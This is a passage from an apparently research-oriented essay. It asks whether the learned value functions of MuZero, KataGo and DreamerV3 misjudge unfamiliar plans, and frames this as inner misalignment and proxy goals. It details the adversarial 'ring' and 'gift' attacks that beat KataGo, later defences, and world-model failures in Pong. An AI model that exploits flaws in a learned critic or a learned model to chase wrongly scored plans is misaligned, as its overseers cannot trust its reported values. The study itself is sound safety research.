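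By the end of training, the prior has learned most of what the search found. In most of these tasks, a trained MuZero agent acts roughly as its prior would, so its behavior is better evidence of its habits than of its current value estimates for the alternatives. The same is true of DreamerV3, which acts without searching.

When Hamrick and colleagues raised the budget to 625 simulations, the median score fell 4.7 points below the baseline, which used 50 simulations in most tasks. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator turned this drop into a gain of only about 2 points.

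Switching the planner to breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the prior, hurt performance far more. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each action once and choose the one with the highest value. Agents that did this played much worse than agents that just followed the prior. Performance also collapsed with the real simulator, where the critic was the only learned part still in use. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the critic makes larger errors after actions the agent seldom takes.

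Longer searches that keep the prior are less risky, especially in board games. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero to play Go with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, and it still matched a search that used the game's actual rules when both had up to 10 seconds. In Atari, its scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations and declined slightly with longer searches.

Guei and colleagues found a sharper contrast. Their agents kept improving with more search in Go and Gomoku, but got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman when the search reached thousands of simulations. Their Ms. Pacman agents scored about 4,500 points in training, while Hamrick and colleagues' agents scored about 45,000, so weak training may explain part of the decline.

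Guei and colleagues also suggest why deep search can work with a poor model. In Go, the values of successive imagined states were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averaging them canceled much of the error. In Pong, the errors tended to be in the same direction, so averaging didn't help, but they stayed small enough to do no harm. Averaging also wouldn't correct a learned preference for lamps, because every imagined path to a lamp would score too high.

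### New levels and new tasks

A new situation sometimes calls for a familiar kind of plan. Anand and colleagues tested MuZero on Procgen, a set of 16 games with program-generated levels. They trained agents on 500 levels of each game and tested them on new levels, with 0 as the lowest possible score and 1 as the highest.

| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, with no model | 0.36 |
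| Q-learning that also learns a model but doesn't plan with it | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, also trained to redraw the screen | 0.57 |
| MuZero, also trained to predict its own later latent states | 0.64 |

Roughly two-thirds of MuZero's advantage over plain Q-learning came from learning a model, and the other third came from planning with it. The extra training in the last two rows made the latent state hold more information than it needed to predict reward, value and policy, and this helped more than planning did. But the extra training needed varied experience, and it barely helped with only 10 training levels.

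Hamrick and colleagues also found that planning could not make up for limited training. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man game and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model raised scores slightly up to 125 simulations, after which they dropped sharply. With the real simulator, scores rose further and began to fall only at 3,125 simulations, but they stayed far below those of agents trained on the test mazes.

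Anand and colleagues also tried new reward functions, using robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. After training on 10 tasks, MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of attempts at those tasks but only 26.5% of attempts at new ones. After training on 45 tasks, the figures were 77.2% and 17.7%. This is weak evidence of bad values, because an agent that has never received the new reward cannot know what to pursue. Anand and colleagues suggest several causes for the low success on new tasks, including that a model trained to predict certain rewards may over-represent the features those rewards depended on.

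The Procgen scores also don't show what goal the agents were pursuing. An agent that scores 0.50 might have the right goal but play badly, or it might be skilled at pursuing a different goal.

### MuZero's descendants and relatives

These experiments date from 2019 to 2024, and later work has extended MuZero's design. *OptionZero* (2025) plans with learned options, sequences of actions that the search treats as one. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) extends UniZero, a descendant of MuZero that searches in its own latent world model, to many tasks at once. But UniZero still trains its world model, prior and critic on data gathered by its own search, so a plan that the search skips still produces no data.

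The same problem is now a central concern for related planners. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) examines models that learn from expert demonstrations. The planner searches for the highest-scoring actions, whether or not an expert would take them, and this pushes the model into latent states it has rarely or never encountered. The paper proposes running the planner's chosen actions, correcting the model's predictions and training on the results. This reduces the model's error in those states, whereas a policy prior only steers the search away from them.

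Other work keeps the planner close to the training data and tries to calculate how much this protects it. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) proves that, for a single prediction step, the model's error on a planner's first candidates is at most its error on the training data plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the mismatch between the candidates and the data. The guarantee no longer applies directly once the planner starts refining its candidates and favoring those with high scores.

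*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) makes the prior's protective role explicit. It treats the agent's current policy as a starting belief and the value estimates as noisy evidence for changing it. Its rule multiplies each action's estimated advantage over the current policy by τ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ² is the uncertainty of the estimate and τ² is the typical spread of true advantages. If the two are equal, the estimated advantage is halved. Agents using this rule performed better overall, including in chess and small-board Go. But the derivation assumes that errors average to zero, so a critic that consistently overrated lamps would still push the policy toward them, only more slowly.

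### How well prediction 4 holds up

The experiments by He and colleagues are the most thorough, but they support a related claim, that MuZero predicts what will happen and the rewards along the way less accurately as plans become less familiar. Byrnes's prediction is about the critic, which He and colleagues left out of both their error measure and their planning tests.

The breadth-first search experiment used exact dynamics, which is the main condition for a fair test. But Hamrick and colleagues inferred the critic's errors from bad play. A critic whose errors were equally large everywhere might cause the same collapse. One move in Sokoban often changes the value of a position only slightly, so an agent that picks the highest of five noisy estimates will often pick the wrong move.

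The most direct evidence comes from TD-MPC2, whose critic overestimated its actor's real returns. Errors in the imagined dynamics did not affect that comparison. Lin and colleagues traced the overestimates to a mismatch between the planner, which gathers the data, and the actor the critic evaluates, which may prefer actions the planner never takes. They then penalized the actor for deviating from the planner's recorded actions.

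Overestimation shrank markedly in all four tasks where it was measured, and average returns on a set of humanoid-robot tasks more than doubled. An actor that only imitated the recorded actions did almost as well. The penalty also changed the policy that the critic had to evaluate, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of distance from past experience, but it is still good evidence that this distance causes critic error.

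*Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a similar diagnosis for agents of this type. It adds that the critic typically overestimates the value of unfamiliar actions and that the search exploits these overestimates. That would make these errors more dangerous than the ones He and colleagues measured without regard to direction.

Prediction 4 therefore probably holds for agents that plan with learned models, although most of the evidence about MuZero's own critic is indirect. Go programs that search with exact rules allow a cleaner test.

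A brain-like AGI could get the same protection by considering only thoughts close to those that had worked before. But an AGI that stayed that close to its habits would have few new ideas, which would make it much less useful. Its record up to that point would also be a poor guide to how it would score a plan unlike any it had tried. To find out, testers would have to follow He and Hamrick in removing the prior, letting the search range freely, and checking the highest-scoring plans in a simulator before the agent could act on them.

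## Go programs with exact rules and a learned value function

KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, searches with the real rules of the game instead of a learned model. This eliminates dynamics error, one of the three sources of error in a plan's score. The rules also determine who has won a finished game, so there is no reward error. If KataGo badly misjudges a position, the error must come from its critic or from the moves its search chooses to examine.

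In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. Adjacent stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, so a strong player has to judge early which groups are safe from capture.

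KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its critic predicts who will win, and a policy prior guides its tree search, as in MuZero. The rules don't determine the opponent's moves, so the search uses the same network for the opponent's replies. If the network overlooks a threat, the search may not examine it for either player.

### An opponent trained to find the critic's errors

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then the strongest version, which searched more as the adversary improved.

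Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and the first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. In a sample of 250 games, the critic always put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5% after KataGo's last move, but KataGo won only 1.2% of those games. A hard-coded rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program, with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won all 1,048 test games when the patched KataGo played without search. Against the original KataGo, it won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is roughly one simulation. It won 82% at 1 million visits and 72% at 10 million, though these two figures come from only 50 games each. KataGo is already superhuman at a few hundred visits, and 10 million visits take more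 than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

The adversary plays Go at about the level of a novice and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by exploiting one weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned to exploit the same weakness from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server.

### Encircled groups

The attack starts with a small group of the adversary's stones that looks doomed. The victim surrounds it with stones that form a ring, and the adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. The victim could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, a move that someone with a few months' experience might find. Instead, it plays elsewhere until it can no longer save the ring, and it loses the game when the adversary captures the ring.

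For most of such a game, the victim's critic estimates the victim's chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

To test whether the ring itself causes the error, Wang and colleagues changed one or two stones so that the ring no longer closed. The changes barely affected the score and left the best moves and the safety of every group the same. Yet many versions of KataGo, when run without search, evaluated the original and changed boards very differently.

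Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated the test with their own Go program on a small board. In a position that Black was winning, the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. Swapping one stone to break the ring cut the estimate to 1.7%. Both boards were equally unusual apart from the ring, so general unfamiliarity can't explain the difference.

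David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts the same liberties repeatedly. As information spreads from stone to stone around a ring, the network may be unable to detect when it has returned to its starting point. If the information went around three times, a ring with 4 liberties would look as safe as a group with 12. Wang and colleagues found a few channels deep in the network whose activity differed sharply between closed and broken rings. Training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. These findings link those channels to the error but don't confirm that the network counts liberties repeatedly.

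### Whether more search removed the error

More search reduced the error but did not remove it. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits per move, had lost to an early version of the adversary. They tested KataGo on the last position in each game that it could still have won. It found a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, and in eight with 500,000. They also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost to the final version at 1 million visits. Even with 1 billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

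The final adversary had learned to set longer traps. In games against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 moves in the games at 1,600 visits.

When the search reaches the capture, the program applies the rules and removes the stones, and the estimate improves. Before that point, the search mostly averages critic estimates that are all too high, so the errors don't cancel. Planning further ahead doesn't automatically shrink them either. The bound on critic error described earlier falls with the number of steps only because of the discount factor. KataGo predicts the final result without a discount, so γ = 1 and the multiplier γᴴ⁻¹ stays at 1 however many steps ahead the program searches.

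In these games, the opponent's optimization exploited KataGo's critic. KataGo generally became harder to beat as it searched more, so the games don't support Byrnes's fifth prediction, that an agent's own search for high-scoring plans exploits its critic.

### Defenses and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from hand-picked ring positions, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary then almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new KataGo, after which it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

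Tseng and colleagues tested later versions and two defenses of their own. The table gives the win rates of ring attacks trained or retrained against each version.

| Victim | Attack's win rate at 4,096 visits | Attack's win rate at the largest budget tested |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 97% | 72% (10 million visits) |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 47% | 17.5% (100,000) |
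| KataGo, December 2023, more of the same training | 65% | 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from newer attacks added | 75% | 56% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 59% | 42% (65,536) |
| New program built on a vision transformer | – | 78% (65,536) |

The December 2023 version also had a weakness unrelated to rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but weakened at higher visit counts. After the developers added examples of the attack to KataGo's training, it won 0% of games against the May 2024 version. The win rate of the ring attack that had won 65% against the December version fell to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new ring attack, which used 9% as much computation as KataGo's training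 and won 75% of games.

The nine-round defense alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary. KataGo learned to beat every earlier attack most of the time, but not the last one. A separate adversary that had never met the intermediate versions won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defense made attacks harder to find.

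Byrnes's proposal implies that a misleading feature should lose its credit once experience contradicts it. KataGo's training contained many such contradictions, but the correction spread only to rings much like those in the training games, even though the variations make almost no difference to a human player.

Researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer to test whether KataGo's type of network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighboring points, so it might evaluate a large ring with a local rule that works only for smaller groups. A reader of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an earlier post about the attack, suggested something similar. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program played at the level of top professionals but still lost to ring attacks. Training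 the winning attack took almost five times as much computation as training the program. However, the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, had already won 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. When both players overrate rings, neither has much reason to attack one, so games rarely expose the mistake. Similarly, the planner in the six-state example never visited an overrated state and so never corrected its value. The researchers did not test the larger, stronger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, which may resist these attacks better.

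### A proxy for safety or a failure of competence

KataGo's critic may have learned to value a proxy for a safe group, such as an inflated liberty count. Or KataGo may still be playing to win but misjudging a rare shape.

Several findings support the proxy explanation. The error depends on a specific feature, usually makes the ring look too safe, and persists in a program that is otherwise superhuman. Tseng and colleagues also found that their vision transformer and a small convolutional program both became more vulnerable to ring attacks as they grew stronger. But this may partly reflect how the attacks were trained, since an adversary that learns to beat strong programs may fail against weak ones. Weaker programs may also escape by luck. Wang and colleagues saw an early version of KataGo do this against an earlier attack on large groups, most of them not rings. It made many unnecessary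 defensive moves, and some happened to save the group.

KataGo's response to search is evidence against it having learned a proxy goal. A robot that has learned to value lamps still heads for a lamp even when it correctly predicts that there is no dock beneath it. By contrast, when KataGo's search shows that it will lose the ring, its estimated chance of winning falls, and it chooses a different move if one can still save the game. KataGo also rarely makes rings in ordinary games, and the adversary has to lure it into making them.

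KataGo and similar programs misjudge other rare shapes, and sometimes underrate a group's safety. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) gives an example from another program trained like AlphaZero. Black can save a group by letting White capture some of its stones and then capturing White's stones. The network's estimates for this problem were the opposite of the truth, and it rated one position at 0.99 for White on a scale from −1 to 1. The study suggests that such patterns may be too rare in the training data.

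The error is therefore better explained as a failure of competence. The critic probably uses a proxy to predict whether a group is safe, but there is little evidence that KataGo pursues that proxy as a goal. A direct test would be to give KataGo a choice between two equally good moves, one of which closes a ring. If it consistently closed the ring, the case for a proxy goal would be much stronger, but neither paper reports such a test. The error still counts as inner misalignment in Byrnes's broad sense, because the value function gives some plans the wrong score.

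The results also support Byrnes's fourth prediction, that the value function is least reliable on novel plans. KataGo's value function made extreme errors in positions that rarely arise in self-play, even though the program had the exact rules of the game. But the single-stone tests show that the size of the error depends both on how unfamiliar a position is and on whether it contains a feature that misleads the value function.

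The evidence on the first prediction, that an agent can value only what it represents, is less clear. Tseng and colleagues describe Go programs as failing to represent cyclic shapes. But the channels that Wang and colleagues found respond differently to closed and broken rings, so KataGo's network contains some information about the difference and may use it badly.

### Agents that learn their own model

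KataGo's losses show that a perfect world model is not enough to make an agent's learned values reliable. MuZero has a similar critic and search, so it could make equally serious errors even if it learned the dynamics exactly. The Go experiments don't show how often it would make them, because nobody in these studies attacked MuZero.

A learned model might also make such errors harder to correct. KataGo's search applies the exact rules, which remove captured stones, so it can reveal that a ring is doomed. MuZero trains its dynamics model and critic together, so both might learn the same mistake. If the dynamics model wrongly predicted that the ring would survive, searching deeper could reinforce the critic's error. MuZero's latent state might also leave out the detail that distinguishes a closed ring from a broken one, whereas KataGo always receives the exact board.

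Other experiments look for errors in learned rules. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests models that learn a game's rules from sequences of moves. One of its attacks chooses the legal move that makes the model most likely to reply with an illegal one. KataGo can't make that kind of error, so we can't learn from its games how often a learned model would make one, or how the error would combine with a bad critic.

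The adversaries' win rates don't measure how often KataGo's critic is wrong in ordinary play, because the adversaries trained specifically to find its worst mistakes. Even without an opponent, an agent's own planner or actor could find similar mistakes while searching for actions that the critic scores highly. If the agent also learns its model of the environment, the planner or actor could exploit errors in that model's predictions too.

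## DreamerV3 and the reliability of its imagined world

Unlike KataGo, which searches with the exact rules of Go, DreamerV3 has to learn a model of how its environment works. Its actor learns entirely from situations that this model generates. If the model loses track of an object or predicts its movement wrongly, the actor learns its behavior, and the critic its values, from situations that contain the mistake.

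DreamerV3 does well at a wide range of tasks, but its imagined world may still be inaccurate. Researchers tested this by freezing the world models of DreamerV3 and similar agents and training new policies inside them. Most of those policies did much worse in the real games than the original agents did.

### How the world model learns

DreamerV3 consists of a world model, a critic and an actor, which train at the same time (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*). The world model is a recurrent state-space model, whose latent state has a deterministic part, h, and a stochastic part, z. The model computes h from the previous latent state and action. It samples z, a set of discrete codes, from probabilities it computes.

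As Oh explains, h carries information over time and z represents uncertainty. For example, a single image of a ball doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so the model needs a memory of earlier images. If the ball could bounce left or right, sampling different values of z can produce rollouts with each outcome.

| Part of the world model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | Previous h, z and action | New h |
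| Encoder | h and the current image | Probabilities for z |
| Dynamics predictor | h alone | Predicted probabilities for z |
| Reward predictor | h and z | Immediate reward |
| Continue predictor | h and z | Whether the episode goes on |
| Decoder | h and z | Reconstructed image |

While the agent plays, the encoder updates z from each new image. An imagined rollout has no images, so the dynamics predictor has to predict z instead. If its prediction leaves out the ball, there is no later image to correct the error.

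The world model trains on remembered sequences of real play, with a total loss of:

prediction loss + dynamics loss + 0.1 × representation loss

The prediction loss measures errors in the reconstructed image and in the predicted reward and continuation signal. The dynamics loss moves the dynamics predictor's probabilities toward the encoder's. The representation loss moves the encoder's probabilities toward the predictor's, which makes the codes easier to predict. This loss has a low weight, which limits how strongly it pushes the encoder to drop details that are hard to predict.

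The last two losses both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Neither loss has any effect when the divergence is below 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits, so a mistake about a small object could go uncorrected. Suppose the encoder is certain of a ball's direction, but the predictor gives equal odds to that direction and one other. If the predictor gets everything else right, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and neither loss corrects the mistake.

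### How the actor and critic learn

Each imagined rollout starts from a remembered real situation and lasts 16 steps. The critic learns to predict a target for each step:

target = r + γc [ (1 − λ)v + λ × next target ]

Here r is the predicted reward, c indicates whether the episode continues, and v is the critic's estimate of what follows. λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the target relies on the rest of the rollout instead of on v. At the end of the rollout, the target is v alone.

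The actor makes an action more likely if its target was higher than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it was lower. A small bonus for unpredictability keeps it exploring. With γ = 0.997, the critic has a large influence on this process, because if the reward were the same at every step forever, the first 16 steps would account for less than 5% of the discounted total.

The actor learns only from imagined rollouts. The critic learns mainly from them, but also from stored real sequences and their real rewards. The real sequences have a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for imagined rollouts. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues added them to improve the critic's estimates where rewards are hard to predict.

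DreamerV3 matched or beat specialized programs on more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. It outperformed MuZero on a benchmark of 57 Atari games while using much less computation. In Minecraft, it received a reward for each of 12 milestones leading to a diamond, and it found diamonds in all ten training runs within 100 million steps, or about 100 days of game time. The researchers had made blocks break faster, because an agent exploring at random would almost never hold down the button long enough to break one.

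"Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models" also tested which training signals shape a useful latent state. DreamerV3 depended mostly on image reconstruction, which MuZero doesn't use. Reconstruction makes the latent state keep more information than reward prediction needs, including irrelevant imagery, but it doesn't guarantee that the model keeps every small object that matters.

### New policies in frozen models

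Pong is a good test because the game depends on one small object, the ball. In the Atari version, the agent moves the right-hand paddle up and down, and the computer controls the left-hand one. A player scores a point when the opponent misses the ball, and the first to 21 points wins. The agent's return is its points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained five published agents: DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER, Simulus and STORM. Each agent repeatedly collects real experience, updates a world model and uses that model to improve its policy. DIAMOND's model generates images, the Simulus model predicts discrete visual tokens, and the other three predict latent states. Each agent had 100,000 steps of real experience, about two hours of play.

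Lu and colleagues then froze each final world model and trained a policy from scratch inside it, using the agent's own learning method. This policy got no learning signal from the real game. The table shows average returns over 20 real games.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
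| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Random play scores about −20.7, so the new DreamerV3 policy had learned nothing useful for the real game. However, the original DreamerV3 agent was also losing on average, and its published score at this budget is only −4.0. For their main Atari results, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues used 500 times as much experience, which might produce a much better model of Pong.

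The researchers repeated the test on all 26 games of the same benchmark, leaving out DIAMOND because it would have needed more than two weeks per game. The new policies scored lower than the original ones in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM.

The drop varied a lot between games. In Boxing, DreamerV3 fell from 82.7 to −0.7, but in Breakout it fell only from 8.6 to 7.4, and in Krull the new policy did better. DreamerV3's new policies beat the standard score for random play in 20 of the 26 games, so its frozen models contained useful information. STORM's new policies scored exactly 0 in 13 games, which is worse than random play in 12 of them.

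Lu and colleagues trained each original agent only once per game, so another run could change any of these scores considerably. But the new policy did worse in 93 of 104 comparisons across four quite different agents, which would be very unlikely if the differences were just noise.

### The disappearing ball

To see what was wrong with the models, Lu and colleagues connected each one to a separate controller that had learned Pong in the real game. The controller chose an action from each generated image, and the model generated the next image, for up to 512 steps. In DreamerV3's model, the ball disappeared. DIAMOND's model lost the player's paddle, TWISTER's produced impossible contacts between ball and paddle, and Simulus's reversed the ball for no reason. STORM's model generated images that didn't properly reflect the controller's actions.

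The generated games looked consistent when the agents' original policies chose the actions. Similarly, MuZero's model was most accurate for the policy that had produced its data. Watching an agent play inside its own model can therefore make the model look better than it is.

Lu and colleagues suspected that the models got too little training signal from the ball. If the ball covers 4 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64-by-64 image, an ordinary image loss that averages over all the pixels gives the ball about 0.1% of the weight, so a model can leave it out with almost no increase in the loss.

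They added a loss equal to the average error over the ball's 4 pixels, multiplied by an adjustable weight. With a weight of 0.1, this loss penalizes errors in those pixels about 100 times as heavily as the ordinary loss does. An image-segmentation program located the ball in the training images.

They trained models with and without the extra loss on the same recorded games, using three random seeds for each, and then trained the same kind of image-based policy inside every model. With the extra loss, the average return rose from −19.2 to −13.4 for DreamerV3, from −9.6 to −1.0 for DIAMOND, from −20.3 to −8.3 for TWISTER and from −16.8 to −5.1 for Simulus. STORM stayed at −21, probably because a clearer ball doesn't help if the imagined game doesn't respond to the player's actions.

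These gains probably overstate the benefit. Lu and colleagues tried three weights for each agent and kept the one with the best returns in the real game. DreamerV3 improved only at a weight of 0.1 and stayed at −21 with 0.01 and 1. The choice of recorded games also mattered. Simulus's policy reached 1.0 without any extra loss when its model trained on games that STORM had played. Still, at least one weight helped four of the five agents on both sets of games, which supports the view that poor modeling of the ball was part of the problem.

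### Whether the model only has to be right nearby

Lu and colleagues suggest that these world models work mainly as local data augmentors, generating variations on the agent's recent experience. New real data keeps correcting the models as the policy changes. Such a model could improve the current policy without reliably simulating the whole game.

DreamerV3's design makes this plausible, because every rollout is short and starts from a real situation. But a survey, *World Models* (2026), distinguishes between using a model to augment the training data and learning a policy directly in latent imagination, as DreamerV3 does. Learning in imagination depends more on the quality of the latent state. If Lu and colleagues are right, DreamerV3 is closer to data augmentation in practice than this classification suggests.

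They tested the idea by freezing the world model partway through training while the agent kept playing real games, collecting data and training its policy. All runs continued to 150% of the normal training length.

| When the model was frozen | DreamerV3 | DIAMOND | TWISTER | Simulus | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| At 50% of normal training | −19.0 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 20.5 | −7.2 |
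| At 75% | −21.0 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
| At 100% | −21.0 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |

If the policy needs constant updates to the world model, freezing the model should hurt performance, and freezing it earlier should hurt more. DreamerV3's performance collapsed whenever the model stopped learning. DIAMOND and TWISTER also got worse, but least when the model was frozen early. Simulus scored higher with a frozen model. STORM did badly after an early freeze but lost almost nothing after a late one. Lu and colleagues conclude that continual updating explains only part of the gap between the agents and their models.

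Comparing this table with the earlier one further supports their explanation. A new policy trained in STORM's final model lost every point, while an existing policy that kept training after the model was frozen at the same stage finished at 20.0. For Simulus, the corresponding scores were −11.6 and 18.9. These models were apparently accurate enough to maintain a skilled policy but not to train a new one, whose poor play leads to situations the model predicts badly.

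A less interesting explanation, however, is that a policy already winning almost every point has little left to learn, so more training may barely change it even if the model is bad. DreamerV3's policy was still weak at the normal stopping point, so further training could change it more, and after that training it lost every point.

Alternatively, the actor and critic may compensate for a bad model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and a third agent on three simple control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. They gave each model a sequence of actions and compared the latent states it predicted with those its encoder computed from the real observations. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their predictions went wrong within a few steps. Models that learned from images had particular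 trouble with velocity.

To find out what was compensating for inaccurate dynamics, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed TD-MPC2's reward predictor, critic and policy and planned with its latent dynamics alone. This worked as well as the full agent where the dynamics were accurate. In two of the image-input tasks, the dynamics were poor and the score dropped sharply, so the removed parts had been compensating for the poor dynamics. The accuracy test used random actions, which are unlike a trained agent's usual behavior, so the models may have been more accurate in the situations the agents normally encountered.

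Both explanations are probably partly right. Local accuracy fits the difference between continuing a policy and starting a new one, and compensation explains how an agent can do well when even its short predictions are poor. Either way, a high score in the environment is weak evidence that the agent's model would support a different policy.

### What Dreamer 4 changed

Dreamer 4 relies much more heavily on a frozen model. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) replaced DreamerV3's recurrent network with a transformer that has 2 billion parameters, including those in the part that compresses images. They trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. They then taught it to imitate the players and predict rewards, froze the transformer, and improved the policy with imagined rollouts. The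 agent never played the real game during training.

Dreamer 4 played 1,000 hour-long test games. It found diamonds in 0.7% of them and made an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine diamonds, in 29%. It was the first agent to learn to get diamonds purely from recorded play. Imagination training improved on imitation alone, especially at the hardest milestones. The diamond rate isn't comparable with DreamerV3's results because DreamerV3 learned by playing, with simplified crafting and faster block-breaking.

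A person also played inside the model, a test similar to Lu and colleagues' test with an outside controller. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. But the model's memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

Dreamer 4 shows that a policy can improve inside a frozen world model without new real data to correct the model. However, it doesn't show that the model could train a policy from scratch. The policy started as an imitation of human players, its rollouts started from recorded situations, and a penalty discouraged it from moving far from the imitated behavior. These restrictions kept the policy in situations where the model was most likely to be accurate, much as MuZero's policy prior does.

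### What the critic can learn about the ball

If DreamerV3's latent state didn't represent the ball, its critic couldn't value a good position relative to the ball. Suppose the paddle is in the middle of the screen and the ball is equally likely to be heading for the paddle or for a corner. A hit will win the point and a miss will lose it. A critic that can't detect the ball has to assign both situations their average value, 0, so the actor isn't consistently trained to move toward the ball. The critic might instead attach value to something that tracks the ball's position, such as the opponent's paddle.

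But the models do seem to represent the ball to some extent. DreamerV3's original policy scored 15 points better than random play, which would be hard to do without tracking the ball. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) didn't test DreamerV3, but it found that linear probes could recover the ball's position in Pong from DIAMOND's internal activity almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Still, a policy trained from scratch in Lu and colleagues' version of DIAMOND averaged only −9.6.

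A world model can represent a feature and still mispredict how actions will change it. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found this in three models trained on a simulated running robot. Probes could read the robot's current speed from the latent state, but the models' predictions of how different actions would affect that speed were less accurate than predicting no effect. A model can have this problem even if it predicts rewards accurately. Among five sizes of TD-MPC2, the largest had one of the smallest reward errors but the worst predictions of how actions changed the robot's movement, and its return collapsed.

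Vakalis also tested DreamerV3 and found that probes, mainly linear ones, could decode the task variable from the encoder's probabilities for z, but not from h or from the codes sampled from those probabilities. The critic receives only h and the sampled codes, although it is a nonlinear network and may extract more from them than the probes did. This result is a reason to test the critic's actual input, not just any layer where a probe succeeds.

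The difference between real and imagined play suggests how the ball could have a real but unreliable value for the agent. In real play, each new image updates the model's estimate of the ball's position. An imagined rollout gets no new images, so the ball can disappear before the agent misses it. The rollout then omits the lost point, and the critic's target is too high.

For example, suppose the agent is certain to lose the next point, so the correct value is about −1. The ball disappears in imagination, and the imagined target is 0. If remembered real play gives the correct target of −1, the weights of 1 and 0.3 move the critic's estimate toward an average of (1 × 0 + 0.3 × −1) / 1.3 = −0.23, which is still negative but much too close to 0.

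New data could correct this in two ways. It gives the critic real rewards, and it trains the world model to track the ball in the situations the policy now reaches. DreamerV3 collapsed after its world model was frozen, even though real experience was still arriving. This suggests that training the world model matters more, at least if Lu and colleagues' version still trained the critic on real sequences. The evidence is indirect because the experiment measured game scores, not the critic's estimates. A direct test would compare those estimates with real returns before and after the freeze, especially when the agent was about to miss the ball.

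The Pong results give limited support to Byrnes's first prediction, that an agent can value only what its world model represents. Improving how the models handled the ball usually produced better policies. But the prediction also implies that an agent without the intended concept will value a substitute, and Lu and colleagues didn't test for one. A substitute would also be hard to detect in a policy that plays no better than chance.

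The new policies' low scores also have two possible causes. A policy might never have learned to win even in the imagined game, because the ball kept disappearing or the paddle didn't respond. Or it might have won easily there by finding moves that score points only because the model is wrong. Lu and colleagues report scores from the real game, but to distinguish these causes, an experimenter would also have to record each policy's score inside the model that trained it.

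## Policies that exploit errors in a learned model

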